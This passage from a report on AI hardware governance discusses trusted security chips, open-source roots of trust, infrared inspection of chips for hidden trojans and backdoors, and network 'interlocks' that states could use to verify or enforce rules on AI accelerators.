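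The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator because it does not need to be as fast, and its designers can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's secrets. *Technical Options* suggests comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. It also suggests using an FPGA, whose uniform structure might be easier to check. An owner could vary the FPGA's configuration without changing the chip's function, so an attacker could not predict which part of the chip would handle the important signals.

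The proposal's main purpose is to let states verify or enforce rules about AI, not to protect an importer from a seller. The processor's firmware could also restrict what the accelerator does, and opening some versions of the enclosure would destroy the accelerator. An importing state would want a version without these features, or at least one that nobody else could control.

Aarne and Petrie name three open-source projects as possible starting points: OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, an operating system with a mathematical proof that its code is correct. OpenTitan and Caliptra provide designs for a root of trust, the component on which a system's other security checks depend. OpenTitan's designs include a complete security chip, while Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into larger chips. A separate chip is easier to inspect because a state can image it without taking apart an accelerator.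 Scher and Thiergart regard OpenTitan as a precedent for processors that several parties can trust, but note that these open designs are far slower than leading AI hardware.

A separate chip could also be in use sooner, because a state could add it to accelerators it already owns, though it would then have to protect the connection between the two. *Technical Options* roughly estimates that if manufacturers instead built the security functions into accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

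### Photographing a chip through its back

Inspecting every unit is also more practical when the chip is small. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) describes how to photograph a chip's circuits while it is still on its board. Silicon blocks visible light but transmits infrared above about 1,000 nanometers. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera and lit the back of a chip with 1,070-nanometer LEDs. The light passed through the silicon and reflected off the lowest metal layers back to the camera.

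The method is cheap and leaves the chip working, but the images are coarse. Huang's sharpest image had pixels 1.13 micrometers wide, close to the limit for this wavelength, while a typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometers tall. Memory blocks and other large structures are clearly visible, but individual gates and changes in doping are not. The method also works only if the back of the chip is exposed, as it is in many modern packages.

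At that resolution, each pixel of an H100 image would cover about 125 transistors. A trojan of a thousand transistors would affect about eight of the image's roughly 640 million pixels, and the inspector would need a reference image to notice the difference.

Huang therefore combines infrared images with self-tests. A trojan can defeat a self-test by including extra circuits that produce the right answers. If the test depends on enough of the chip's internal state, those circuits have to be large enough to show up in the image. The chip's designer has to build in a suitable test, so this is an option for a new security chip but not for an H100 that a state already owns.

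*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (May 2026), a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, examined how much memory someone could hide in a 22 nm chip. If nobody images the chip, a designer could hide several kilobytes that become accessible only after a secret sequence of commands. Infrared images would reveal any extra memory block and any extra columns in an existing one. Huang could not rule out an extra row added by someone able to customize the memory at the factory. He estimates that an attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes this way, which is still enough for an encryption key.

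The chip in those images, the Baochip-1x, is a mostly open security chip that Huang designed for this kind of inspection. He added his own processors to unused space on a chip designed mainly by the company Crossbar. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* explains that every part of the chip that can compute on data is open to inspection. The closed parts include the voltage regulators and the circuit that generates the clock signal. Huang compares them to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged, though he accepts that they could contain backdoors. The comparison is less reassuring about kill switches, since interrupting the clock or the power is an easy way to stop a chip.

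### What a small trusted chip can vouch for

Even a trustworthy security chip does not make the accelerator next to it trustworthy. The security chip could be a decoy, or the accelerator could feed it false information.

*Technical Options* proposes an "interlock" that avoids part of this problem. The trusted chip sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. It checks this traffic and treats the accelerator as a black box, so it does not rely on anything the accelerator reports about itself. The owner can verify that no other path exists by inspecting the board and the enclosure, which is much easier than inspecting 80 billion transistors.

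An interlock could reject commands from anyone but the owner and encrypt everything that leaves, so an eavesdropper on the network would learn little. It would have to keep up with the traffic. One of Nvidia's recent network cards handles up to 100 gigabytes a second and has programmable processors and encryption hardware, so a similar card from a trusted manufacturer could serve as an interlock on the network connection. The H100's direct links to other GPUs carry about 4.5 times as much in each direction, so it may be more practical to put a whole group of GPUs behind one interlock.

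However, an interlock would let through both stolen data hidden in legitimate answers and trigger values hidden in legitimate input. It also could not prevent a counter inside the accelerator from shutting it down when the counter reached its limit.
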